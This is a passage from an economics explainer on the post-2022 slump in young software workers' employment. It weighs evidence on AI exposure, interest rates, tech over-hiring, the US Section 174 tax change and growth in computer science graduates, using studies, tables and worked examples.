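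Exposed and less exposed jobs should have followed parallel trends within each employer before ChatGPT. Lodefalk and colleagues tested this, and the test failed for all six age groups. The differences before ChatGPT were about as large as the average effect they found for young workers afterwards, which was only 1%. However, young workers in exposed jobs had if anything been gaining slightly before 2022, so a continuation of that trend would hide a later fall. When the team re-ran the analysis with a made-up event in July 2022, the estimates stayed roughly flat through 2023 and dropped only in 2024.

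A more serious problem is that the occupation register ends in 2023, so some workers cannot be matched to a job type from 2024 onward. Lodefalk and colleagues say this explains part of the fall among exposed young workers in their raw series. Comparing jobs within the same employer solves the problem only if missing records are equally common in exposed and less exposed jobs. The steep decline starts in the first half of 2024, just after the register ends, so the 5.5% estimate may be too high.

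### Finland and Norway

Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, repeated the Stanford analysis with data on the whole Finnish population. They found no systematic loss of young workers' jobs linked to AI exposure, and no lasting difference in pay. Employment of early-career workers fell modestly, which they attribute to demographic change. According to Lodefalk and colleagues, the Finnish study used the same kind of within-firm comparison as the Stanford one, so a weaker method does not explain why it found no AI effect.

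Facius and Iacono, whose Norwegian data go back to 2015, found the same pattern as in the United States and Sweden, but the effects were too small to be statistically significant, according to Science Norway.

The Finnish result counts against the view that AI cuts junior jobs wherever it arrives, since Finnish companies could use the same chatbots as Swedish ones. It also counts against the interest-rate explanation, because young Finns in AI-exposed jobs did not fall behind after the European Central Bank, which sets Finland's rates, began raising them in July 2022. Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that structural and policy differences protected young Finns, but nobody has yet shown which ones.

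### The Stanford team's revised date

In the raw ADP data, employment of young workers in exposed jobs starts to fall relative to that of their peers at about the time of ChatGPT's release. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues published a note showing that this timing is partly a coincidence. They added controls for each firm's overall employment over time, which remove the effect of anything that affects a whole company at once. If a software firm loses its funding and cuts every kind of job by a tenth, the lost junior jobs add to the decline in exposed work in the raw data, but with the controls there is no gap because the firm's other jobs fell just as much.

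With these controls, the gap becomes significant only in 2024. The team accepted that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier declines. But the controlled gap kept growing, from 13% in July 2025 to about 16% in October.

A 2024 start fits AI better than a 2022 start, because by 2024 companies had had time to buy and install business versions of the tools. But a gap that grew slowly from 2022 might not become statistically significant until 2024, so it may have begun before then.

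*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August 2026 summary of the revised paper, reports that the controlled estimates still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to specification choices since the team changed how it assigns people to occupations. The team now leads with a simpler raw comparison, which does not remove the effect of company-wide cuts. The 2024 date therefore rests on the estimates the team trusts less. Tucker's work at the Census Bureau points to an earlier date. It finds that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, though some of that trend may be older, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026).

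| Evidence | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts, New York Fed economists | Exposed occupations began losing ground to others | Before 2022 |
| Technical hiring, Raymond and Dillon | Hiring rate began to fall | March 2022 |
| Adverts, Iscenko and Curto Millet | Adverts in the most exposed occupations peaked | March–April 2022 |
| Unemployment claims, Frank and colleagues | Risk in exposed occupations began to rise | Early 2022 |
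| Swedish adverts, Lodefalk and colleagues | Exposed occupations fell behind | After April 2022, or after ChatGPT with a different exposure score |
| ADP payrolls with firm controls, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Gap among 22 to 25-year-olds became significant | 2024 |
| Swedish payrolls, Lodefalk and colleagues | Gap among 22 to 25-year-olds began to widen steeply | First half of 2024 |

Job adverts and unemployment claims had mostly begun to worsen by spring 2022, while the gaps in young workers' employment within firms appeared in 2024. Something other than AI may have started the slump, with AI adding to it later, or employment may have been slow to reflect a single slump that began in 2022.

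### Could employers have acted before the tools were ready?

Iscenko and Curto Millet's point about slow AI adoption assumes that a firm has to install AI before it stops hiring. But a manager who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 could have left a junior vacancy empty in January to see how the technology developed. Expectations about AI could therefore explain why employment fell so soon after ChatGPT's release.

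Expectations about AI cannot easily explain a fall in spring 2022. Managers in office and legal work, as well as in software, would have had to foresee ChatGPT more than seven months before its release. Some software managers may have drawn conclusions from the Copilot beta, but Frank and colleagues point out that unemployment risk also rose early in occupations where Copilot was not useful.

There is also some experimental evidence that expectations about AI do not affect hiring much. In a randomised experiment cited by Frank and colleagues, Brüll and colleagues showed employers evidence of what AI can do in white-collar jobs. The employers concluded that AI could automate more of the work than they had thought, but they did not change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new roles and more training. These were only stated plans, though, and employers may still cut hiring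 when they set their budgets.

### AI has no single start date

Most of these studies date AI from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, but the technology did not suddenly improve that day. Frank and colleagues describe the launch as a jump in public awareness. They cite estimates that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

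If AI's effect built up gradually as the technology improved, there might be no visible break at ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the absence of one in the New York Fed's job-advert data is only modest evidence against AI as a cause. Even a clear break at that point would be only modest evidence for AI, because the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly at the time.

AI is also too easy to blame if the start date of the decline is flexible. A decline that began in early 2023 fits the release of ChatGPT, one that began in 2024 fits the business tools, and one that began in 2025 fits coding agents. Almost any date after November 2022 fits some AI product, so a match on its own is weak evidence. A decline that began in early 2022 is more informative because few AI products that could explain it were available then.

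### The gap kept widening after rates fell

The Stanford team's best timing argument for AI is that the gap in the ADP data kept growing after interest rates began to fall. US rates peaked in July 2023 and started falling in September 2024, yet the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. If high rates had caused the gap, it should arguably have stopped growing as they came down. The team adds that by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, so the later decline took them below their old level and was not just the end of the boom.

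This evidence is weaker than it looks because it measures headcount rather than hiring. As the example of the ageing profession showed, a single cut in hiring keeps shrinking the 22 to 25 age group for four years. If employers cut hiring more in exposed jobs in 2022 and 2023, the headcount gap would keep widening into 2026 or 2027 even if hiring never fell again. The New York Fed's data on job adverts fit this explanation, since the gap in adverts stopped growing after 2023 while the payroll gap continued to widen. However, adverts do not measure hiring directly, and the two studies score exposure differently.

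The large boom-time intakes were also turning 26 in these years, and rates in June 2026 were still far above their 2021 level.

The effect of a hiring cut in 2022 and 2023 will have passed through the age group by about 2027. If the gap is still widening in 2028, neither ageing nor the original rate rises will still be a good explanation.

### What timing can and cannot show

The slump began too early for AI to be its sole cause. Technical hiring and adverts for exposed work were falling by spring 2022, before companies could buy Copilot or anyone could use ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues note that adverts for software developers also peaked in early 2022. Timing also counts against interest rates as the only reason exposed jobs fell behind, because the New York Fed economists find that the gap opened before 2022.

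But a cause that arrived late can still be large. Suppose a company was hiring juniors at a rate of 100 a year in March 2022, 80 a year when ChatGPT came out and 60 a year in 2024. The fall over the whole period is 40, and its timing is not in dispute. AI's share still depends on what would have happened after ChatGPT's release without it:

| Hiring in 2024 without AI | Reason | Jobs lost to AI | AI's share of the fall |
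|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Rates kept rising until July 2023 and hiring would have kept falling | 0 | None |
| 80 | The other causes had done all their damage by November 2022 | 20 | Half |
| 90 | Firms would have begun to recover from over-hiring | 30 | Three quarters |

The Swedish advert figures don't isolate AI's effect either. Adverts for exposed occupations fell by 0.127 after the rate rise and by a further 0.062 after ChatGPT's release. The second fall is a third of the total, but it reflects everything that affected those occupations after November 2022, including the Riksbank's rate rises, which continued until September 2023.

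## Estimating the effect of interest rates, over-hiring and tax rules

If AI did not start the slump, the most likely causes are higher interest rates, over-hiring during the boom and a change in US tax law. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, estimates that interest-rate shocks explain at most a quarter of the decline for young workers in AI-exposed industries. Other researchers have measured how much the tax change cut research spending, but nobody appears to have measured how many software jobs it eliminated. There is no agreed estimate of the effect of over-hiring.

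### How higher interest rates reduce junior hiring

A junior engineer usually costs more than they contribute at first, because they are still learning and senior engineers spend time teaching them. The employer earns that money back later if the junior stays. Hiring a beginner is therefore an investment, and is less attractive when interest rates are high.

Take a made-up junior who costs the company $70,000 net now and then brings in $20,000 a year more than they cost for four years. The returns add up to $80,000, so the hire seems to make $10,000. But the company could have earned interest on the $70,000, or avoided borrowing it, so money that arrives later is worth less to it today. At an interest rate r, the hire is worth:

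value = −70,000 + 20,000/(1 + r) + 20,000/(1 + r)² + 20,000/(1 + r)³ + 20,000/(1 + r)⁴

| | Value today at 2% | Value today at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost now | −$70,000 | −$70,000 |
| Return in year 1 | $19,608 | $18,692 |
| Return in year 2 | $19,223 | $17,469 |
| Return in year 3 | $18,846 | $16,326 |
| Return in year 4 | $18,477 | $15,258 |
| Value of the hire | about +$6,200 | about −$2,300 |

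The same junior engineer is worth hiring at an interest rate of 2% but not at 7%, with a break-even rate of about 5.6%. An experienced engineer is a safer hire. If one costs $20,000 net to recruit and then returns $10,000 a year for four years, the hire is worth about $18,100 at 2% and about $13,900 at 7%.

The five-point rise takes only 11% off the value of the junior's returns, so it stops only hires that were already marginal. Companies also make this calculation with their own rate, which is usually higher than the Federal Reserve's policy rate and may not rise by the full five points. Other factors, such as how long the junior stays, can matter more than the interest rate. If the junior leaves after three years instead of four, the company loses about $12,300 even at 2%.

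AI can also lead the firm to cancel the same vacancy. If a coding assistant reduces the value of the junior's work by 10%, from $20,000 to $18,000 a year, the firm loses about $1,500 on the hire at a 2% interest rate. The missing job advert alone would not show whether AI or higher interest rates were the cause.

Higher rates also affect start-ups through their investors. A venture capital fund buys a share of a young company in the hope of profits many years away, and distant profits lose the most value when rates rise. At a 2% rate, a $100 profit is worth $98 today if it arrives next year and $82 if it arrives in ten years. At 7%, those values fall to $93 and $51. Venture investment in US companies reached about $330 billion in 2021, roughly twice the 2020 total, according to the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association. It fell to about $238 billion in 2022 and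 $171 billion in 2023. Many start-ups pay their engineers out of money they have raised, so they had to slow or stop hiring even if their product was doing well.

### The boom in headcount and its reversal

The annual reports of large technology companies show how fast they grew. These figures cover staff of every kind in every country, not only engineers in the US:

| Employees | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
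|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google), December | 118,899 | 135,301 | 156,500 | 190,234 | 182,502 |
| Meta (Facebook), December | 44,942 | 58,604 | 71,970 | 86,482 | 67,317 |
| Microsoft, June | 144,000 | 163,000 | 181,000 | 221,000 | 221,000 |

Meta's workforce nearly doubled in three years, then shrank by 22% in one. The company announced its first big round of layoffs, more than 11,000 people, on 9 November 2022. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told staff he had wrongly expected the pandemic surge in online activity to last. In January 2023 Microsoft announced 10,000 layoffs and Alphabet 12,000. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company had "hired for a different economic reality". Executives would rather blame the economy than their own planning, so these statements aren't strong evidence about causes. But none of them blamed the cuts on AI replacing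 workers, and Meta announced its layoffs three weeks before ChatGPT came out, too early for ChatGPT to be the reason.

Apart from Meta, the reversal looks small. Alphabet shrank by 4% in 2023 and Microsoft didn't shrink at all, and the three companies together still had 53% more staff than in 2019. But hiring can fall sharply even when headcount doesn't, because a growing company needs people for new positions as well as replacements. Microsoft added 40,000 people in the year to June 2022, some of them by buying other companies. If a tenth of its staff left each year and it filled every new position by recruiting, it would have needed about 58,000 recruits that year and about 22,000 the next, a 62% fall in hiring with headcount flat.

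The effect of over-hiring also wears off. Suppose a company needs 100 engineers in 2022 but has 115, and its needs grow by 5% a year. It has no reason to add anyone until 2025, when it will need about 116. Over-hiring of that size could explain three years of weak hiring, but not four or five.

That calculation assumes that the company grows 5% a year. If higher interest rates cut growth to 2%, the surplus takes seven years to disappear. The same staff were not surplus in 2021, when interest rates were low, but became surplus when rates rose. Over-hiring is therefore partly an effect of interest rates, and adding separate estimates of the two counts some jobs twice. Over-hiring also overlaps with the effect of AI, because a manager who expects coding tools to improve may decide that the company hired too many people in 2021.

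### What earlier downturns did to beginners

Ordinary downturns hurt young workers more than others, even without new technology. Forsythe (2022), in *Why Don't Firms Hire Young Workers During Recessions?*, found that when the US economy contracts, hiring of young workers falls faster than hiring of experienced workers. Neither the mix of jobs on offer nor young people's decisions about whether to work accounted for the difference. Forsythe's explanation is that when many experienced people need jobs, companies choose them over beginners.

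Unemployment across the US economy has stayed fairly low since 2022, so the comparison with a recession is only approximate. But the technology layoffs put many experienced engineers on the market at once, while fewer companies were recruiting. A graduate applying for a junior post in 2023 might have been competing against someone with three years' experience at Meta. Forsythe's result means that a slump that hits beginners hardest is not, by itself, evidence that AI caused it.

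The dot-com bust of 2000 to 2002 is the closest precedent for software. Bai, Li and Ma, in *Thy Bust, My Boom*, used Census Bureau data to follow companies outside the technology sector in regions where technology firms made mass layoffs. Those companies grew, especially the small and young ones, and the lasting gains went to companies that used the chance to hire skilled workers and invest in technology. Some laid-off technology workers therefore found work elsewhere, and figures for technology firms alone would overstate the loss. The study covers employment in general, so it doesn't show how new graduates did. A small manufacturer that could suddenly afford an experienced programmer may have had less need for a beginner.

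### Measuring which jobs react to interest rates

Researchers agree that higher interest rates reduce employment, but dispute whether they reduce it more in AI-exposed jobs than in other jobs. The Stanford team's evidence on this comes from *The heterogeneous impact of monetary policy on the US labor market* (Zens, Böck and Zörner, 2020).

Zens and colleagues used the Current Population Survey to calculate quarterly unemployment rates for 32 groups of occupations from 1978 to early 2019. Comparing these rates directly with interest rates would be misleading, because the Federal Reserve tends to raise interest rates when the economy is strong and unemployment is falling. So they added 146 other economic indicators and estimated how the Federal Reserve normally responds to economic conditions. They treated any change in the policy rate that this normal response did not explain as a "shock",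 then tracked unemployment in each group for six years after a shock.

Transport and material-moving workers, such as truck drivers and freight handlers, suffered most, while medical occupations hardly reacted. Groups reacted more if they did more manual work or were concentrated in industries that follow the business cycle. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched these results with AI exposure scores, which is the basis for their claim that AI-exposed jobs are less sensitive to interest rates. The gap among young workers also persists when they control for this sensitivity.

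However, the measure may be a poor guide to software after 2021. It averages four decades of data that end before the pandemic boom, and for most of that time software was a much smaller employer. High rates hurt construction and transport because people borrow less to buy houses and goods. They hurt software partly by reducing venture funding and the value of distant profits, and an average across four decades and the whole economy would reflect those effects only weakly. None of the 32 occupation groups is specific to software developers, and the measure doesn't separate young workers from old. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the groups are coarse and that young workers may react to interest rates differently from the workforce as a whole.

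It also measures unemployment rather than hiring. Like unemployment claims, it misses graduates who have never had a job, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job.

One of the paper's results suggests that software jobs are sensitive to interest rates. Jobs that employers could easily move abroad reacted more strongly to rate rises, apparently because companies under pressure look for cheaper staff. Programming does not have to be done on site, so it should rank as easy to move abroad. But the same regressions have only 32 data points, and abstract work, which describes most programming, had no clear effect either way.

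Zens and colleagues also found that unemployment takes three or more years to adjust fully to a rate change, longer than after other kinds of shock. The Stanford team treats the widening gap after July 2023, when rates peaked, as evidence against interest rates as the cause. But if the lag Zens and colleagues found still holds, the last rate rises of 2023 would have kept affecting employment until at least mid-2026.

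### Tucker's estimate of the interest-rate share

Tucker's paper estimates the contribution of interest rates. It uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau compiles from administrative records that link workers to their employers. Unlike most sources in this debate, these cover hires directly. Tucker ranked each combination of industry and state by AI exposure and followed workers aged 22 to 24.

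In the most exposed fifth of cells, early-career hires dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed down. After statistical adjustment, early-career employment in these cells fell by 12% over the next ten quarters, up to mid-2025, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. Most of the fall came from the drop in hires. Earnings growth for young workers in the most exposed industries also slowed slightly. A handful of sectors make up most of the exposed group, but the link between exposure and weaker hiring appears in most sectors.

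The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this doesn't mean that hiring had returned to its earlier level, because the rate is hires divided by employment. If employers with 1,000 young workers hire 200 in a year, the rate is 20%. If employment falls to 880 and hires to 176, the rate is still 20%, with 24 fewer people hired.

To estimate the effect of monetary policy, Tucker used local projections. This method measures how employment and hiring in each industry group changed in each quarter after past monetary policy surprises. On average, industries with high AI exposure were no more sensitive to these surprises than others. Unlike the Zens measure, Tucker's compares industries and covers hiring and separations as well as employment.

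Tucker then combined the estimated responses with the monetary policy shocks that actually occurred, a method called historical decomposition. As a made-up example, if each shock of one percentage point cuts young workers' relative employment by 2%, shocks adding up to 1.5 points account for a 3% fall. In the actual data, shocks up to 2023 could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by the second quarter of 2025, or about 3 percentage points of the 12% fall. Tucker found no evidence that the shocks could explain how quickly hires fell in the most exposed industries.

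The ceiling of a quarter applies only to unexpected rate rises. Once inflation had taken off in 2022, investors expected many of the later rises. Expected rises still make venture funding scarce and junior hires unprofitable, so the total contribution of higher rates could exceed a quarter. Frank and colleagues could account for the whole narrowing in their unemployment data using the level of the policy rate, but their method can't separate the effect of high rates from that of everything else that happened at the same time.

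The remaining three quarters include the effects of over-hiring, the tax change and anything else that hit exposed industries harder, so they are not Tucker's estimate of the effect of AI. In some of Tucker's comparisons, trends in young workers' employment and hiring were already shifting around the start of the pandemic. Tucker suggests remote work and rising education levels in AI-exposed occupations as possible reasons.

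The sudden changes in hiring are stronger evidence for an effect of AI. When ChatGPT was released, hiring of young workers dropped abruptly compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries, both to replace people who had left and to fill new jobs. Higher interest rates or a surplus of staff should reduce hiring of beginners more gradually, as they had already been doing for months. But something else that happened that winter, such as the big technology layoffs, could also have caused the abrupt drop.

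The main limitation for software is that the data sort people by industry, not occupation. A receptionist at a software company counts as exposed, and a young programmer at a retailer probably doesn't. Tucker's estimate of a quarter covers exposed industries as a whole. The share could be higher for software, which depends more on venture capital than accounting or insurance does.

### The tax change

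Until 2022, Section 174 of the US tax code let companies deduct the full cost of research from their taxable profit in the year they spent the money. The 2017 tax law ended this to help pay for cutting the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. For tax years beginning after 31 December 2021, companies had to spread domestic research costs over five years and foreign ones over fifteen, as the IRS explains in *Rev. Proc. 2025-28* (2025). Software development counts as research, so the rule applied to engineers' salaries.

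Because deductions start at the midpoint of the first year, the five years stretch over six tax returns: 10% in the first, 20% in each of the next four and 10% in the last. Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, gives the example of a small company that spends $1 million on developers and makes no profit. It must have $1 million of revenue, and it can deduct only $100,000 of the salaries, so it owes 21% of $900,000. If revenue and salaries then stay the same, the tax bills continue for five years:

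| Year | Share of a year's salaries it can deduct | Profit for tax purposes | Tax at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $900,000 | $189,000 |
| 2 | 30% | $700,000 | $147,000 |
| 3 | 50% | $500,000 | $105,000 |
| 4 | 70% | $300,000 | $63,000 |
| 5 | 90% | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| 6 | 100% | $0 | $0 |

The company pays $525,000 without having made a profit. For a large company that can borrow easily, the same rule mostly delays the tax saving. Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, calculate the cost for the average company in their sample, which spends $304 million a year on research. After discounting, the tax saving on one year's spending was worth $63.8 million under the old rule and is worth $53.0 million under the new one, a difference of about 3.6 cents per dollar spent. But the saving in the first year is only $6.4 million, so the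 company has about 19 cents less cash per dollar spent that year than it would have had under the old rule.

Cowx and colleagues measured how companies responded to the tax rule. It first applied to financial years that began in 2022, so it affected companies whose year ended in December 2022 but not those whose year ended that September, October or November. They compared these two groups, which included 1,011 public companies. The cash tax rate of the affected companies rose by about 10 percentage points, from an average of about 20%. Their research spending fell by about 4.5% relative to the unaffected companies. Among the most research-intensive companies, the fall was 11.6%, or $18 billion in total. Companies that were short of money cut research, while the others largely maintained it and reduced share buybacks and capital investment.

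The two groups had similar trends before 2022, which supports the comparison. However, companies with a September year-end closed their books before the Federal Reserve's rate rises in autumn 2022, unlike companies with a December year-end, so a little of the 4.5% could be the effect of those rises. When the researchers kept only the affected companies that mentioned the rule in their accounts, the estimate was the same size but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). The comparison companies also knew that the rule would reach them within a year, and if they cut spending early, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

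The study doesn't measure jobs, but at least half of research spending goes on the wages of scientists and engineers, so some of the cut probably reached hiring. As a rough guide, the companies Raymond and Dillon studied recruited about 30% of their technical staff each year. A company with 100 engineers that wanted 4.5% fewer, and reduced numbers only by hiring less, would recruit 25 or 26 people instead of 30, a fall of about 15%. For the most research-intensive companies, the same calculation gives a fall of nearly 40%, though many of those will be drug developers, not software firms. These estimates assume that the whole cut came out of staff numbers, and the falls would last only one year if spending then held steady.

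Other figures in this debate are forecasts or anecdotes. Before the rule took effect, ITIF's *R&D Amortization Rule in 2017 Tax Law Will Cut U.S. Growth* (2021) predicted that it would lead to the loss of 48,000 jobs. ITIF is a Washington think tank that was urging Congress to repeal the rule. Even if all of those jobs were coding jobs, they would be less than 1% of the nearly six million implied by Crane and Soto's figures. EY (2019), a study done with an industry coalition, also forecast lower research spending. Quartz linked the rule to more than half a million technology layoffs since early 2023, but that total includes layoffs for every reason.

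The deduction was also worth little to many of the start-ups that hire beginners. *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States* (Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) found that in 2012 to 2016 the law offered the average company 41 cents of tax benefit per dollar of research. Small, young companies that were losing money got only 23 cents, because they had no profits to set the deductions against. A start-up with no revenue owed no tax under either rule. The worst-hit companies were those like Orosz's example, whose revenue covered their salaries with little left over.

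Timing also counts against the tax change as the trigger. Many companies expected Congress to repeal the rule and did not plan for it, and small ones often found out only when they finished their 2022 tax returns in 2023, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. By then, technical hiring had been falling since March 2022. The rule could still have made hiring worse in 2023 and 2024. Orosz, who has criticised it at length, thinks it was "likely not the main cause" and blames the end of near-zero interest rates.

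Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, for tax years beginning after 2024. Small businesses could claim back the extra tax they had paid since 2022, and larger ones could deduct their remaining research costs over one or two years. Foreign research still has to be deducted over fifteen years, which now makes an engineer in the US cheaper for tax purposes than one abroad. The staffing agency Burtch Works saw demand for developers rise by 15 to 20%, which a report summarised in PYMNTS's *New Tax Deduction Encourages R&D Hiring in US* partly attributed to the new deduction, but this evidence comes from one agency in one summer. Nearly a year after the change, software adverts on Indeed were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, which makes it unlikely that the tax rule was holding most of them back.

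## Accounting for the growth in computer science graduates

US universities awarded about 40,000 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2010 and 108,500 in 2022. More beginners therefore compete for each job, which helps explain why some graduates can't find one. But having more applicants gives employers no reason to employ fewer juniors, so the growth in graduates cannot by itself explain the 20% fall in the number of young developers.

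### How many graduates there are

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, counts degrees in computer and information sciences. The figures up to 2020–21 come from NCES (2022), and the provisional figures for 2021–22 come from NCES (2023).

| Academic year | Bachelor's degrees | Change on previous year | Master's degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 39,593 | +4.2% | 17,955 |
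| 2010–11 | 43,066 | +8.8% | 19,516 |
| 2011–12 | 47,406 | +10.1% | 20,925 |
| 2012–13 | 50,961 | +7.5% | 22,782 |
| 2013–14 | 55,271 | +8.5% | 24,514 |
| 2014–15 | 59,586 | +7.8% | 31,475 |
| 2015–16 | 64,402 | +8.1% | 40,130 |
| 2016–17 | 71,416 | +10.9% | 46,553 |
| 2017–18 | 79,597 | +11.5% | 46,468 |
| 2018–19 | 88,638 | +11.4% | 45,671 |
| 2019–20 | 97,054 | +9.5% | 51,527 |
| 2020–21 | 104,874 | +8.1% | 54,174 |
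| 2021–22 | 108,503 | +3.5% | 51,338 |

Computing's share of all bachelor's degrees rose from 2.5% in 2010–11 to 5.4% in 2021–22. Because the growth was steady, a sudden surge of graduates is unlikely to have started the slump. Software job adverts peaked in spring 2022, at the end of the academic year with the slowest growth in graduates for over a decade.

Figures for later years are partial or compiled differently. The National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects enrolment records from colleges, counted 112,720 people earning computing bachelor's degrees in 2022–23 (*Computer Science Has Highest Increase in Bachelor's Earners*). Its series doesn't exactly match the federal one, and its 2013–14 count of 51,696 is about 6% lower than that of NCES.

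The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys university computing departments every year. The 83 departments it has tracked since 2020 awarded a record 32,266 computer science bachelor's degrees in 2025, up 12.8% from 2024. These departments account for a minority of the national total and may not be typical, but the jump suggests that growth in graduate numbers sped up again three years into the slump.

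### Enrolling in the boom, graduating into the slump

Students choose a subject long before they look for work. A computing degree takes roughly four years to finish, according to CRA, which attributes the record number of graduates in 2025 to a surge in enrolment after the pandemic. Someone who started in autumn 2021 chose computing while companies were hiring at record speed and Indeed's index of software adverts was rising towards more than double its pre-pandemic level. By February 2025, a few months before that student graduated, the index had fallen to a third below that pre-pandemic level.

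Computer science has gone through similar cycles before. The number of degrees awarded each year kept rising through the dot-com bust, from 37,788 in 1999–2000 to 59,488 in 2003–04, and then fell by 36% over five years. An earlier boom peaked at 42,337 degrees in 1985–86, and the number fell by 42% within ten years. Generative AI played no part in either cycle, so a large number of graduates entering the market after jobs have disappeared is not evidence of AI's effect.

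Students have now reacted to the current slump too. In autumn 2025, computing enrolment fell by 8.1% among undergraduates at four-year colleges, to about 606,000, and by 14.0% among graduate students, to about 190,000, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). The combined fall was about 84,000 students. Some of them moved to data science, which the Clearinghouse counts separately, but that field had only about 80,000 students in total, so it cannot have absorbed most of the loss.

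Undergraduate computing enrolment then fell faster. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published on 29 October, reports that computing enrolment fell by another 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level. Final figures are due in January. If they confirm the preliminary ones, four-year colleges have lost nearly a fifth of their computing students in two years.

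Very little of this has reached the job market yet. Students who started a bachelor's degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in about 2030. In CRA's departments, the number of new computer science majors peaked in 2024 and fell 12.9% in 2025, so the number of degrees should peak about four years later, in 2028. Some of the effect will come sooner. Enrolment figures include students in every year of their degree, and any who switch to another subject halfway through would have graduated before 2030. Master's students usually finish within two years, and CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that total enrolment in computer science master's programmes fell by about 26% in 2025.

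The smaller intakes therefore can't explain changes in employment data that end in mid-2026. From about 2029, they will make the data harder to interpret, because fewer graduates would reduce the number of young developers even if employers wanted as many as before. Part of that reduction may be due to AI. Matthew Holsapple of the Clearinghouse told Michigan Public (2026) that the rise of AI is one reason students are turning away from computer science, along with the drop in international students.

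### What a glut of graduates should do

A simple supply-and-demand model shows which facts a glut can explain. Let *w* be a junior's pay in thousands of dollars. Suppose companies want to employ 180 − *w* juniors and 20 + *w* people want those jobs, so as pay rises, companies want fewer juniors and more people apply. The two numbers are equal when *w* is 80, with 100 juniors earning $80,000.

Now suppose 20 more graduates want a job at every level of pay. The number of applicants becomes 40 + *w*, which equals 180 − *w* when *w* is 70. Pay drops to $70,000 and companies employ 110 juniors. The table gives this case and three others. The two right-hand columns show what happens if pay stays at $80,000.

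| Change | Pay, if it adjusts | Juniors in work, if pay adjusts | Juniors in work, if pay is rigid | Jobless, if pay is rigid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 more people want jobs | $70,000 | 110 | 100 | 20 |
| Companies want 20 fewer juniors | $70,000 | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| Both of these at once | $60,000 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| 20 fewer people want jobs | $90,000 | 90 | 80 | 0 |

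More graduates never reduce the number of juniors in work. They raise it if pay can fall and leave it unchanged if pay is rigid. Unemployment alone is a poor guide to the cause because, when pay is rigid, either 20 extra graduates or 20 lost positions would leave 20 more people without work. If both happen, each accounts for half of the 40 jobless graduates, but lower demand accounts for all 20 lost jobs. Growth in the number of graduates can therefore explain much of a rise in graduate unemployment without explaining any of the fall in the number of young developers in work.

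A glut can appear without a surge in graduates if demand grows more slowly. On Crane and Soto's figures, the US was adding more than 250,000 coding jobs a year before November 2022 and has added about 60,000 a year since. Universities awarded about 160,000 bachelor's and master's degrees in computing in 2021–22. These figures show that the market could easily absorb that many graduates in 2021 but had difficulty doing so two years later. They can't be used to calculate how many graduates miss out, because employers also need to replace people who retire or change careers, and many coders studied something else.

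By a rough calculation, the growth in graduates accounts for a quarter to a third of the increased difficulty of finding a job. Suppose there were 100 openings for every 100 graduates in 2022. Suppose also that openings then fell by 29%, as technical hiring did in Raymond and Dillon's sample, and that the number of graduates rose by 15%, which is a guess because the national figures stop in 2023. That leaves 71 openings for 115 graduates, or 62 per 100. The fall in openings alone would have left 71 per 100, and the extra graduates alone would have left 87. The extra graduates therefore account for between 9 and 13 of the 38 lost openings per 100 graduates, depending on which change comes first in the calculation.

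### What happened to young developers' pay

If a glut were the main problem and pay could adjust, beginners' pay should have fallen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined inflation-adjusted annual base salaries in the ADP records and found little difference in pay trends by age or AI exposure. Software developers were a slight exception. After ChatGPT's release, pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than pay for older developers, the opposite of what a glut predicts, although the gap had narrowed by the time the data ended in June 2026.

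Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the young developers' gains. One is that fewer people were offering to do the work, which would raise pay and reduce employment, as in the last row of the table. That is hard to reconcile with record numbers of computing graduates, unless many of them chose other careers or stayed at university.

The more likely reason is that the mix of young developers changed. For example, if five juniors at large companies each earn $120,000 and five at small ones each earn $70,000, the average is $95,000. If the small companies then lose two of their juniors and don't replace them, the average for the remaining eight is $101,250, almost 7% higher, though nobody has had a raise.

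For exposed jobs in general, the team tried to limit this problem by looking separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew more slowly in the more exposed jobs, but this was true of older workers too. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship with AI exposure. Looking only at new hires removes the distortion from having fewer newcomers in the average, but it doesn't help if low-paying employers are the ones that stopped hiring.

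ADP's base salary also leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares, which matter a great deal in software. If a large technology company cut the yearly shares it offers juniors from $40,000 to $20,000 but kept the salary at $120,000, total pay would fall by 12.5% and the ADP records would show no change. Cuts like these could be widespread without appearing in this data.

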